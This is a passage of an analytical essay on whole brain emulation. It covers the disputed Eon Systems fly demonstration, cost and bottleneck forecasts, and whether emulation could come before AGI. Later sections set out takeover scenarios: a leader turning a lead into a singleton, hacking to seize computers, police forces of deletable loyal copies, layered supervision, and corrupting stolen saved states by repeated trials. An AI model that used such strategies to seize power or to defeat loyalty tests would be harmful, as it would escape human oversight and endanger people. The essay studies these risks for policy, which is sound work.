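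Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that data is what models of every size lack most. Different settings of a model can produce the same activity, so a model may match the recorded activity even if its settings are wrong. Researchers can narrow down the settings by recording cells in a living animal and stimulating them one by one. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's nerve cells at once while telling each cell apart. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that such a recording will never be possible for the human brain. Human emulation would therefore depend on the rules they hope to learn from smaller animals.

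### The fly that Eon Systems announced

In March 2026 an American start-up, Eon Systems, appeared to have made this account out of date. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, posted a video in which a virtual fly walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and began to eat. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the company said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fly.

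A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the work more modestly. The team had joined existing parts: Shiu's brain model, another group's model of fly vision, and a virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts what the body touches or tastes into activity in the matching sensory cells and updates the brain model. It then moves the body based on the activity of a few of the cells that carry commands to the body, of which a real fly has more than 1,000.

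Controllers separate from the brain model move the fly's legs. They were already trained to imitate how flies walk, and the brain model's output only steers them and sets their speed. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each command cell affects the body. The company says the visual activity in the video is somewhat "decorative", because it has little effect on what the fly does. Learning, hormones and hunger are largely missing.

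The sharpest criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which itself works on brain emulation. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with built-in walking can hide almost any fault in the brain model, and that even random signals could produce something that looked like a fly. Carboncopies wants one test that compares activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly, both during a task and at rest, and another that checks whether the model carries the memories of a particular fly. Eon's demonstration passed neither test, and the company does not now claim that it did.

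Researchers have since extended the argument about random signals. In *The digital sphinx*, they attach a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and train the link between them to reproduce a fly's walk. If a worm's brain can appear to walk like a fly after such training, walking is poor evidence that anyone has emulated a fly's brain.

Some of Eon's advisers objected too. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who had privately urged the company not to claim an upload "unless you had damn good evidence". Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment. According to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, much of the fly research community had thought a real upload was probably decades away.

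The critics are right about the headline claim, and Eon's technical account supports them on most points of fact. Eon did show that one team can quickly assemble public brain data and free software into a working system. Hobbyists repeated this in September 2026, connecting a newly released connectome of a male fly to video games and a robot. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault checked the projects whose code he could find and reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of them lacked a complete loop from sensing to movement, and that nobody has uploaded a fly.

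### Which ingredient will come last

Small animals offer the only direct evidence, and for them neuroscience is clearly the last requirement to be met, after scanning and computing power. Biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans in 1986, and its 302 nerve cells need almost no computing power, yet after 40 years models reproduce only its basic behaviours. A single graphics chip can simulate a nervous system the size of a fly's. If someone now discovered how to turn the fly's connectome into a faithful emulation, copies would be cheap immediately.

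The order could be different in humans, because scanning and computing become harder as brains grow, while knowledge gained from one species may carry over to another. If the rules learned from small animals hold for mammals, scanning could be the bottleneck for a human emulation. The cost of reconstructing a cell has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to $100, halving a little more than seven times in roughly 40 years. Reaching one cent would take 13 more halvings, or about 70 years at the same pace. Automated proofreading should shorten this considerably, and a government might pay far more than $1 billion for a scan because it could make any number of copies from it.

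A large budget could already buy the hardware for a human-scale emulation built from simple cell models. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates that such a model needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations a second. An Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip holds 288 gigabytes, so the model would need about 3,500 to 10,400 chips. Assuming each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the rest of the machine, meeting the memory requirement alone would cost about $170 million to $520 million. Faster processing and better links between chips would add to the cost.

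If that price halved every two years, it would reach $1 million in the early 2040s. By 2064, Sandberg's median date, the price would be between $300 and $1,000. An emulation that first worked in that year would have an overshoot of 1,000 to 3,000, and there would be no gap.

This calculation fails if emulating a brain requires a much more detailed model. Sandberg's most demanding feasible runs, which tracked the brain's proteins, used about 10¹⁴ times as much computing power as the web estimate. That is 46 halvings, or more than 90 years at the two-year pace, so hardware would very probably be the last technology to arrive. Nobody knows which details matter, and Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question in the field. Experiments on flies and fish could begin to answer it long before anyone scans a human brain.

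Current evidence suggests that neuroscience or scanning is more likely to be the final obstacle, so governments should not count on a long period of expensive emulations. They would be in a better position if scanning came last, because a project to scan a human brain would need thousands of microscopes in buildings the size of chip factories, which outsiders could hardly miss. Sandberg points out that most emulations might then descend from a few scanned people. A breakthrough in neuroscience could come from a small team, decades after outsiders had stopped paying attention.

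A faithful mouse emulation would be the clearest warning, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to attract massive investment in human emulation. The time from then to a human emulation would again depend on what was missing. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many nerve cells as a mouse brain, so if computing power were the only obstacle, a project with a fixed budget would have to wait about 20 years for the price of computing to halve about ten times. If computers were already powerful enough and the neuroscience carried over from mice to humans, only scanning a human brain would remain.

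## Whether to speed up, delay or reorder emulation research

Before the first emulation runs, governments and funders can speed up emulation research, delay it or change its order. Money can speed up some ingredients of emulation more easily than others. Salamon and Shulman discuss these ingredients in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. They describe computer hardware as hard to influence. They think brain imaging can be automated and that funders could speed up the neuroscience, which they consider the most likely bottleneck.

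### Why delay could make the change more abrupt

Hanson argued against delay in the magazine Extropy in 1994. He reasoned that computers would keep improving while politicians held up emulation, so the first emulations after a long delay would be fast and cheap to copy. That would make the change more sudden and increase the risk of military and social instability. He expected delay to have the opposite effect for machines that build products atom by atom, because ordinary factories would have time to catch up and the new machines would make less difference.

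Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also conclude that developing emulation sooner is broadly safer, because computers would be slower then and the impact more gradual.

Both arguments depend on whether computing, scanning or neuroscience is ready last. Suppose that the richest project can spend $1 billion on a computer, that a computer at this price can first run one human-speed emulation in 2040, and that the price then halves every two years. The table shows what happens if scanning and neuroscience are ready at different dates.

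| Science ready | First emulation | Price of its computer | Price reaches $1 million or less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2040 | $1 billion | 2060 | 20 years |
| 2040 | 2040 | $1 billion | 2060 | 20 years |
| 2050 | 2050 | $31 million | 2060 | 10 years |
| 2060 | 2060 | $1 million | 2060 | none |
| 2070 | 2070 | $31,000 | 2070 | none |

If a ban delayed the science from 2040 to 2060, the first emulation would run 20 years later, but million-dollar copies would appear in the same year as without the ban. Lawmakers would lose 20 years in which they could have watched a few expensive emulations at work. A delay beyond 2060 would postpone cheap copies too. Governments might use the extra years well, but they would have no working emulation to learn from. Finishing the science in 2030 instead of 2040 would gain nothing, because nobody could yet afford the computer.

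Speeding up research helps most if the science would otherwise be ready soon after the first affordable computer. On the earlier estimate for simple cell models, the hardware price falls to $1 million in the early 2040s, so researchers would have to solve both scanning and neuroscience within about 15 years to finish before then. If they would otherwise finish in 2090, finishing in 2085 would hardly help, since copies would be very cheap from the start either way.

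Hanson also thinks that delay would increase inequality among emulations. Compared with latecomers, the first few would have more experience, lower costs and a proven record. If scanning a new person cost far more than copying an existing emulation, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. Cheaper computers make copying cheaper, so this advantage would grow with delay.

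But scanning could also become cheaper during a delay, which Hanson doesn't account for. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before anyone fully understands them, because this would increase the initial population of emulations. A laboratory could store many scans before the neuroscience was ready, and a breakthrough would then make them all usable. If scanning came last, the first person scanned would have no competitors. Eckersley and Sandberg call this prediction weaker than the one about slow computers and more dependent on the scenario. Leaving neuroscience until last also conflicts with the hope for a gradual change, because computers might be very cheap by the time it succeeded.

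### Emulation first as a route to safer AI

Salamon and Shulman want emulation early for a different reason. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Its goals could be very unlike human goals, and they argue that most of the large changes a powerful AI could make to the world would kill people. An emulation would start with a person's values, so its behavior would be easier to predict.

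They don't think a world of emulations would last, because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than biological ones. They ask whether AGI would be safer if emulations built it, and their main argument for this concerns arms races. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the next country. If the leader in an AI race had the same lead, and its emulated researchers ran a thousand times faster than people, they would experience 4,000 years before the rival caught up and could spend some of that time on safety.

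The leader could also test an emulation repeatedly from a saved state to learn how it would behave in a particular role. Computers would seem relatively slow to fast emulations, which might help the emulations keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

This plan needs the fast hardware that Eckersley and Sandberg hope to avoid. If computers can barely run an emulation at human speed, a four-year lead gives emulated researchers only four years to think. A funder who wants a gradual change has to give up most of the benefit of speed, at least at first.

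*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a similar plan by a researcher known as davidad. He would emulate AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, and run the emulations faster. He called the plan the first concrete one he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, "given unlimited funding".

Salamon was least certain that anyone could make emulation come first. Better computers, brain images and neuroscience would speed up both emulation and brain-like AI, and she and Shulman don't know which would gain more. They also mention the reverse order, in which a partly controlled AGI helps create emulations, which then help build more advanced AI. They conclude only that accelerating emulation is worth investigating.

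### Whether partial progress mostly helps AI

One critic argued in 2026 that research towards emulation does harm unless it succeeds almost completely, because what researchers would learn on the way is dangerous. The critic thinks a finished human emulation might be worth its risks, because it could improve its own intelligence and then stop AI from wiping out humanity.

Some parts of the brain are much easier to reproduce than others, so partial emulations will exist well before a whole one. Even an accurate long-term model of a single nerve cell would count as a partial emulation. Researchers who lacked data on some part of the brain would be tempted to fill the gap with machine learning, adjusting the model until it did something useful. This is easier than finding the rule that human cells follow, so the model could become more capable without working more like a human brain.

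An AI company could then copy the useful part, for example by taking a model of a mouse's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, enlarging it many times and training it further. The critic thinks secrecy wouldn't prevent this for long, because methods spread as people change jobs, and merely learning that something is possible helps others repeat it. The critic concludes that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would be bad for the world.

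Some supporters of emulation research want its results to spread into computing. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes brain models as a tool for studying nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". The critic also mentions Flourish, a company with about $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist speaks of discovering the brain's "core algorithm".

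Past experience is less alarming, since few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI. The critic accepts this and attributes it to the slow progress of neuroscience. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, roughly estimates how much emulation spending would speed up AI. It assumes that neuroscience contributes 3 per cent of AI progress and that $100 million is 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. The product is 0.21 per cent of a year, so spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day. A more generous allowance for neuroscience gives about four days. Both estimates rely on past averages, which are a poor guide to what would happen if somebody discovered how the cortex learns.

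Another researcher accepts the case against projects that aim at a whole human emulation but defends mapping the brain's wiring. The researcher argues that AI developers would learn little useful from a complete map, because neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the cortex. Alignment researchers could learn more from it about the few thousand specialised groups of cells that produce innate drives, including those behind compassion. The critic answers that publishing such a map would probably still make partial emulations easier to build.

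A second reply is that AI companies are already advancing quickly without help from brain research. If governments don't stop them, they will build superhuman AI first, and if governments do stop them, nobody can exploit the partial emulations. The critic disputes the second claim, because brain research would continue during a ban on AI and could produce the algorithms the ban was meant to prevent.

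The critic is right to see a problem in hoping that emulation comes first, because that hope assumes a human brain can do something important that existing AI can't. If so, computers will have part of that ability before anyone emulates a complete human mind, and AI developers will want it. If not, AI developers have less to steal from emulation research, but there is also less reason to think that emulated researchers could outpace AI. Publishing only wiring maps would reduce the risk without removing it.

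### Whether emulation would arrive in time

The memo's author doubts that emulation will matter during the arrival of AGI and superintelligence, and forecasts that AGI will probably arrive within five to ten years and almost certainly before human emulation. The author developed many of the memo's figures with the AI model Claude and presents them as rough.

If AGI arrived tomorrow, emulation would still take about another year. AI could design experiments and trace the wiring, but it couldn't get rid of the slow physical work. Nerve cells grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, and preparing brain tissue takes several weeks. Technicians would also need to scan at least one mouse brain to check that they were recording the right things, since they couldn't repeat a human scan on the same person. The memo's very optimistic estimate is six months in total, though over a year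 is more likely.

The human scan would still need a large factory. The memo's cheapest method swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can distinguish the synapses. Scanning one human brain in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes and, at the peak, 1,500 to 4,000 workers. At today's prices, the microscopes would cost up to $4 billion.

Early emulations would then have to compete with AI. The memo's central estimate is that one emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, costing $40,000 an hour. One per cent of the AI chips forecast for the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations. Because the chips would have to exchange signals, each emulation could run at only about five times human speed. A four-year lead would then give it 20 years of thinking time, rather than the 4,000 it would have at 1,000 times human speed.

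| What the money or chips would buy | Memo's estimate |
|---|---|
| One hour of work by a senior professional | about $200 |
| One hour of work by an emulation of that person | $8,000 to $40,000 |
| AI models that could run on one emulation's chips | 1,250 to 2,500 |

The comparison with human workers won't last. If computing costs halve every two years, $40,000 falls to $200 in about 15 years. But the same improvement makes AI cheaper too, so emulations don't catch up with it on cost. The author also argues that the brain did not evolve for efficient computing, and that engineers could train an AI to do almost any mental task better for less money. Emulations would be useful only for tasks that required a human being or a particular person.

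Supporters of emulation would answer that trust is such a requirement. The author replies that engineers can inspect an AI's internal workings more closely than a brain's, and that a slightly wrong rule for how synapses change could alter an emulation's personality the way long-term drug use alters a person's. One defender of emulation points out that ordinary people can test whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse, whereas progress in AI alignment is hard to measure. Passing such a test would be good evidence that the method reproduces a mouse's brain, but not that an emulated human could be trusted with great power.

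The memo leaves one case in which spending on emulation now might reduce the risk from AI. Governments would have to agree on a worldwide moratorium on AI development and keep it in place until emulations were ready. Early funding would matter only if the moratorium lasted long enough for emulation to arrive with that funding but would collapse before emulation could arrive without it. A secure moratorium would give emulation time to arrive without early funding, and a very fragile one would collapse too soon for the funding to help.

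Suppose that the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, that emulation takes T months to build, and that early research saves a small number of months, Δ. The chance that the collapse falls in that interval is about

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This chance is largest when h = 1/T. The author takes T as 12 months and estimates that spending $100 million now would save 0.3 months, which makes the largest chance just under 1 per cent. The author uses 0.3 per cent instead because the timing is unlikely to be so favourable.

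Two further guesses complete the estimate. The author allows a 1 per cent chance that emulations would be useful and that the world would agree on a moratorium, and supposes that emulations arriving in time would then cut existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, by 10 percentage points:

0.003 × 0.01 × 10 percentage points = 0.0003 percentage points

Spending $100 million would bring a reduction of about three in a million, which the memo's author expresses as 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars. The rate is 1.5 for a $10 million programme and 0.05 for a $1 billion programme, because extra money saves less and less time. The author thinks the small programme might be worth its cost but the large one would not be.

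If the chance of a useful moratorium were 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, each of these results would be ten times higher. The estimate also leaves out the dangers of emulation itself and any use for emulations after superintelligence arrives. It is an argument against spending heavily on emulation as protection from AI, but it has little bearing on whether governments should prepare rules for emulation.

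### Choosing the first people

If billions of workers could be copied from a few dozen people, a government would care greatly who those people were. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes influencing the character of early emulations "through careful selection, testing, and cultivation". He hopes benevolent early emulations would shape the later population before competition among emulations produced inhuman values.

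A project would choose candidates, scan them and save the state of each emulation. Because all copies of a saved state start with the same motives and loyalties, testers could examine some of them with psychological tests and staged situations while observing the software directly. Operators would delete each copy after it had worked for a limited time and start a fresh one, so that experience had little chance to change a copy's values. This works only with emulations that accept deletion.

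Emulations could be tested much more thoroughly than any human candidate. A restarted emulation remembers nothing of the previous trial, so testers could observe its response to thousands of temptations. But if they missed a flaw, every copy would have it. A staged situation might also not show how someone would behave after gaining real power over billions of people.

Testers would first have to establish that the emulation was accurate. Hanson expects early models with faulty emotional regulation to go mad or attempt suicide. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, would use tests of what an emulation can do to guide how faithful it needs to be. Sandberg told Gizmodo that an emulation might have rights but be unable to express its wishes. Someone else would then have to decide whether to keep running it, and a volunteer's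 consent before the scan might not settle what the damaged emulation would want.

Shulman doesn't specify who should choose the candidates. Unless the law says otherwise, whoever pays for the scans will choose them. Investors would favour people who work hard for little money, as Hanson predicts, while a ruler might favour people loyal to him. Shulman warns that copies with fixed loyalties could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian one. His method makes motives stable whether they are good or bad, so who chooses the candidates matters at least as much as how good the tests are.

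The pool of volunteers would also be unusual, because the scan destroys the brain. Shulman cites a survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Slightly more than a third of the philosophers surveyed believed, or leaned towards believing, that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. People who expect to die in the scanner will seldom volunteer while healthy. Hanson suggests that many of the first emulations might be cryonics patients, whose bodies were frozen after death in the hope of later revival, if legal permission to dissect their brains were easier to get. Nobody would have selected them for their character or been able to interview them before the scan.

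A volunteer can consent to the use of his own brain, but not on behalf of the workers his copies would replace or the citizens they might police. An elected government has a better claim than a private firm to choose whom to copy for its own country, but no claim to choose for other countries. It could reduce the harm from a bad choice by letting several independent bodies each select some of the candidates and by limiting the number of copies of any one person. This would keep a single flaw from spreading to the whole population, but it would also make the workforce less uniform and less predictable.

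### What one funder or state can decide alone

A single rich funder can speed up emulation but cannot delay it for long. Many laboratories study the ingredients of emulation for medical and scientific reasons, and their work would continue if a foundation stopped funding human emulation. Similarly, Hanson expects a ban in one country to postpone emulation only until another country develops it.

A funder can still choose which research to support. It could pay for experiments on flies and fish that show how much detail an emulation needs, which would help predict whether hardware will be the last necessary technology to arrive. It could fund maps of the brain's wiring and tests of an emulation's accuracy, while leaving research on the brain's learning rules to others. It could require grantees to assess the risk to AI safety before they publish a method. Whether grantees should release their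 software openly depends largely on computer security.

A state can decide who may scan a human brain on its territory, what consent the volunteer must give and who owns the resulting file. It can make these rules before anyone has a valuable scan, and they would be useful whether the first emulation proved cheap or expensive. It can also decide how any project it funds selects people to emulate. But if a foreign project finishes first, others will have chosen whom to emulate first. A state acting alone also cannot ensure that emulation arrives before AGI unless it can stop AI development in every other country.

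## Whether one power could take control and keep it

A state whose laboratory built the first emulation would have the only emulations until somebody else caught up. If it used that time to stop every rival from building or copying them, it would become a singleton. Staying one is a separate problem, because soldiers and officials can overthrow even a government that has no foreign rivals.

### How much thinking time a lead could buy

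Salamon and Shulman reach their figure of 4,000 years by multiplying a four-year lead by a speed a thousand times human:

thinking time = lead × speed

The figure assumes plenty of hardware. Since faster emulations need proportionally more computing power, the leader must choose between more minds and faster ones. The table shows what the leader could run on $1 billion of computers at three levels of overshoot, which is the number of human-speed emulations that $1 million of hardware can run.

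| Overshoot | Emulations at human speed | Or emulations at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |

In the first case, a four-year lead gives the leader only four years of one person's thought. In the last, a thousand researchers could each experience 4,000 years. However, spending more money may not make emulations run that fast. At the 2026 memo's limit of about five times human speed, each researcher would experience only 20 years. A human mind also may not stay sane through centuries of experience. If it couldn't, the leader would have to restart its researchers from saved states every few decades, and each new group would have to study what the last one had written.

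Four years was also an unusually long lead. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The second country was about 49 months behind with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. Half of these gaps were four months or less, and in many cases spying or published information helped the country that was behind. A four-month lead would amount to 333 years for emulations running at a thousand times human speed, but only 20 months for emulations running at five times.

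### Work that runs on calendar time

A fast emulation could write a program or check a proof in a few minutes of calendar time. But builders would still take years to finish a chip factory, ships would still take weeks to cross an ocean, and many experiments would run no faster. Suppose that a fraction p of the work needed to defeat the leader's rivals is thinking, that the rest is physical, and that emulations speed up only the thinking, by a factor s. Then

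effective lead = lead ÷ (p/s + 1 − p)

A four-year lead would let the leader do as much work as people could do in the following times:

| Share of the work that is thinking | Emulations at 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 14 years | 40 years |
| 99% | 19 years | 364 years |
| 100% | 20 years | 4,000 years |

If half the work in a project is physical, emulations running at a thousand times human speed would finish it only slightly sooner than emulations running at five times human speed. The figure of 4,000 years applies only to work that needs no factories, laboratories or troops. Emulated engineers might reduce the physical share, for instance by designing robots that build faster or simulations that replace experiments, but building the robots would first take physical work.

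This affects which way of taking power would be quickest. Salamon and Shulman mention that a clan of copies could take over by economic means or by hacking. Growing richer than every other country requires factories and trade, while breaking into computers takes almost nothing but thinking, and an attacker who succeeded could run more emulations on the captured machines. Rivals could protect themselves by keeping weapons and other vital systems off any network, so hacking alone might not disarm them.

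Theft could end the lead at any time. A raw scan would be of little use without the software that interprets it, but a thief who took a saved state and the program that runs it would have a trained worker immediately. If the worker had spent centuries on research, the thief would get the results too. If the chance of a successful theft were 2 per cent a month, the leader would have a 38 per cent chance of keeping its secret for four years. At 5 per cent a month, it would have less than a 9 per cent chance. These rates are invented, but they show that fairly good security may not be enough over several years. After a theft, the balance of power would depend mostly on hardware, because a leader with ten times as much as the thief could still run ten times as many emulations.

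### Why a leader might hold back

Bostrom calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". He thinks the United States may have had one, or could have got one, while it alone had nuclear weapons. Some intellectuals, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted it to launch a first strike or threaten one. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946. Under the plan, an international agency would have taken over nuclear technology, and no permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. Stalin rejected it because the other members could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies. The United States did not become a singleton during its four-year nuclear monopoly.

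One reason was that a nuclear war of conquest would have killed enormous numbers of people. States also seldom gamble everything they have for a chance of much more. A leading power that could disarm everyone at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would be more tempted to take control.

Conspirators also have reason to distrust one another. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, sixty of whom seize power and exclude the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and so on. Each of the original hundred may therefore prefer to keep the established rules. Emulation would weaken this restraint if the leader could staff the operation with copies that had the same goal and no wish to rule for themselves. But the people giving the copies orders would still have reason to distrust each other.

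### A second transition

Several powers might acquire emulations at about the same time, but the balance of power between them might not last. Bostrom describes a possible "second transition", another technological change big and fast enough to give one of the remaining powers a decisive advantage. In his main example, emulated researchers discover how to build AI that improves itself. A new military technology might have the same effect.

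By then, research would run so fast that a small lead could matter. At a thousand times human speed, a project ten days ahead of its rival would have 27 years of extra thinking time. If it completed self-improving AI on the first of those days, it would have nine days to act before its rival caught up. That might be long enough to take over computers, though not to build an army.

Bostrom adds that spying might speed up as much as research does. If a rival could copy each discovery within an hour, a ten-day lead would never build up. Whether one power pulls ahead depends on how fast the second transition happens compared with everything else, including how fast ideas spread. So a tie in the race for emulation is weak evidence that the world will stay divided. If AI develops this far before anyone emulates a human brain, the contest Bostrom describes will take place without emulations, and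 whoever wins it will decide what happens to emulations.

### Police and soldiers from one saved state

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who might change their minds. Shulman thinks a power that won control could fill these jobs with permanently loyal emulations, by copying a tested saved state and replacing each copy before experience changes its values. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations that accept deletion for their shared aims.

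Replacing copies more often reduces the number who are disloyal at any one time. Suppose that every copy starts out loyal and that one in ten would turn against the government within a year. If operators replace copies once a year, about 5 per cent will be disloyal on average, or 50,000 in a force of a million. If they replace them every week, the share falls to about 0.1 per cent, or 1,000. The example assumes that copies change their minds independently, but an event that turned one against the government might turn all those who witnessed it.

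Shulman suggests that such a force could include one copy for each of a country's other residents, enough to observe people in great detail. If hardware for each copy cost $1,000 a year, a country of 50 million people would pay $50 billion a year. If each copy needed a $1 million computer that lasted five years, the cost would be $10 trillion a year before electricity, more than the output of almost any country. Any government would therefore need cheap hardware before it could use emulations for total surveillance.

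The police would need supervision too. Bostrom describes a hierarchy in which each layer of supervisors is half the size of the layer it watches. A million workers would have 500,000 supervisors, who would have 250,000 supervisors of their own, and so on:

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

However many layers of supervision there are, the supervisors never outnumber the workers, so supervision at most doubles the computing needed. Supervisors could pause, delete or reward their subordinates, reset them to an earlier state, or stage a fake invitation to join a conspiracy. Bostrom admits that this resembles a North Korean labour camp. He suggests using only volunteers who could withdraw at any time, and giving them comfortable surroundings. Those who leave would be stored, with a promise to restart them in a better world.

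*Superintelligence* proposes this hierarchy as a way to control enhanced minds, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies Shulman's idea to AI. A regime could save a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of it. Leaders with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would need far fewer human supporters, and could hold on to their power and values. So a ruler might have such a force without scanning a brain. An emulation would differ from these AIs in that testers would know it as a human being, and it might object to its orders as a human being would.

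### Why copies might accept deletion

Few people today would take a job that ended in their death after a week, but Shulman thinks some would feel differently if copies of them carried on. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity (overlapping chains of memory, intention and character) rather than personal identity itself. Someone who agreed might regard deletion as a small loss if a nearly identical copy kept running. The survey of philosophers that Shulman cites gives this only partial support, because it asked about a copy made to replace the original. A worker who accepts deletion because a thousand other copies are running must identify with people who branched off from the same saved state and will never remember the worker's week.

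Other people might believe that deletion is death and still accept it. In Shulman's example, a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies took up her projects and commitments. A person who judges actions only by their results might agree to be deleted and replaced by a copy that would do more good.

Even a selfish person might have reason to create unselfish copies. Suppose A plans to make copies B and C and cares equally about both. If B cares only about itself, it may harm C for its own gain, which A doesn't want. A therefore does best if B and C each care about the other as much as about themselves, and will want to train them to do so. This explains how concern for other copies might spread, but it doesn't show that the training would work.

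A superorganism needs members who put the group's aims above their own lives, though they can disagree about almost everything else. Sharing a personality isn't enough, because identical selfish copies would compete for the same resources. A reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that copies who all value the individual above everything would gain little from agreeing.

### Why such groups might prosper

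Shulman argues that loyal, deletable emulations would be better workers than emulations that insist on staying alive. If so, governments could use them without sacrificing output. People's output varies with tiredness, boredom and distraction. An operator could regularly save an emulation's state, identify the state in which it worked best, and start a copy from that state for every short job. Shulman thinks this might increase productivity several-fold for tasks that take less than an hour.

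Training would benefit even more. An operator could teach a skill to thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them all, keep the best one and start the next round from it. The operator could also try changes to the emulation software that imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most of these changes would probably damage the mind, so a group whose members refused deletion would have to support huge numbers of damaged copies.

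If wages were at subsistence level, a small productivity advantage would let a superorganism outbid ordinary emulations for hardware. Suppose that ordinary emulations earn $1,000 a year, just enough to pay for their hardware, and that a superorganism's members produce 10 per cent more. The superorganism can pay up to $1,100 for the same computers, a price nobody else can afford. Shulman expects superorganisms to make up most of the emulated population unless regulators or a singleton prevent it.

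A law that protected emulations from deletion might help superorganisms further. Bostrom notes that an ordinary employer would then have to support every worker it no longer needed, while a superorganism's members would delete themselves. If employers may delete workers without their consent, superorganisms lose much of this advantage, though they still need less supervision and have less office politics.

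A group copied from one person would have a narrower range of talents than its rivals. Bostrom suggests that copies of one versatile person could train in different professions, or that a superorganism could include several families of copies if they all shared its goal.

### Hanson's reply

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that people who share values coordinate better, but doubts that the benefits of shared values always outweigh the drawbacks. He points out that the parts of a brain or the members of a team share aims much more closely than the members of a species, a nation or the whole world do. If sharing values were useful and had few drawbacks at every scale, evolution and competition should have produced more of it at the larger scales.

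He attributes Shulman's optimism to the idea that a mind's values are like a small file that takes almost no effort to copy into every part of a large system. But values may not be separable from everything else a mind knows. When parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work.

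Replacing workers with copies from a single saved state avoids this drift, but Hanson thinks it has a large disadvantage. Copies that stay in different jobs adapt to them and discover better ways of working. It may be impossible to merge all these improvements into one mind, so a central version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Selecting for loyalty may also reduce mental agility. Evolution and culture have already made people good at forming loyal teams, so selecting for even more loyalty would probably weaken some other ability.

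Hanson argues that contracts could provide most of the gains Shulman expects. Before making a copy, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with a certain sum and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Such agreements would remove unproductive workers without requiring devotion to a group. Emulations would need property rights in any case, to protect them from theft or enslavement by other families of copies, and extending those rights to dealings within a family would take little extra effort. Hanson accepts that workers trained from the same saved state will coordinate a little better and that organisations may become somewhat larger, but he sees no reason why one should cover the world.

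Hanson's view is more convincing as a forecast of how markets would develop, since firms have grown large by using contracts among people with very different values. It is less reassuring about what a government could do. Contracts work because courts and police enforce them, and somebody has to ensure that the police are loyal. A ruler also doesn't need police who would be worth their cost in a competitive market, and a singleton can keep inefficient ones because no rival state will overtake it. The costs Hanson describes would therefore seriously handicap a power that was still trying to win, but would matter much less after it had won.

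A singleton would still face the problem he raises about learning. A police force restored every week from a state saved in 2060 would gradually lose touch with the society it policed. To update the saved state each year, the government would have to let a copy live through that year, and the copy's values might change. Tests could catch a sudden change of loyalty, but perhaps not a slight one that grew over hundreds of updates.

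### How a force of copies could fail

Copies of one person make the same mistakes. If the original overlooks a certain kind of fraud or trusts people who speak a certain way, every officer in a police force of copies will too, so having a second officer check the first will help little. Human officers also share prejudices, but they differ enough that one of them may notice a mistake.

Enemies could exploit this uniformity. If they stole the saved state, they could run it on their own computers and try thousands of bribes, threats and arguments until one worked. The same approach would then have a good chance of working on every officer. The tests a government uses to find a loyal mind would also help enemies find a way to corrupt it. Using several unrelated families of copies would make this harder, but the government would have to test each family separately and stop them from turning against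 one another.

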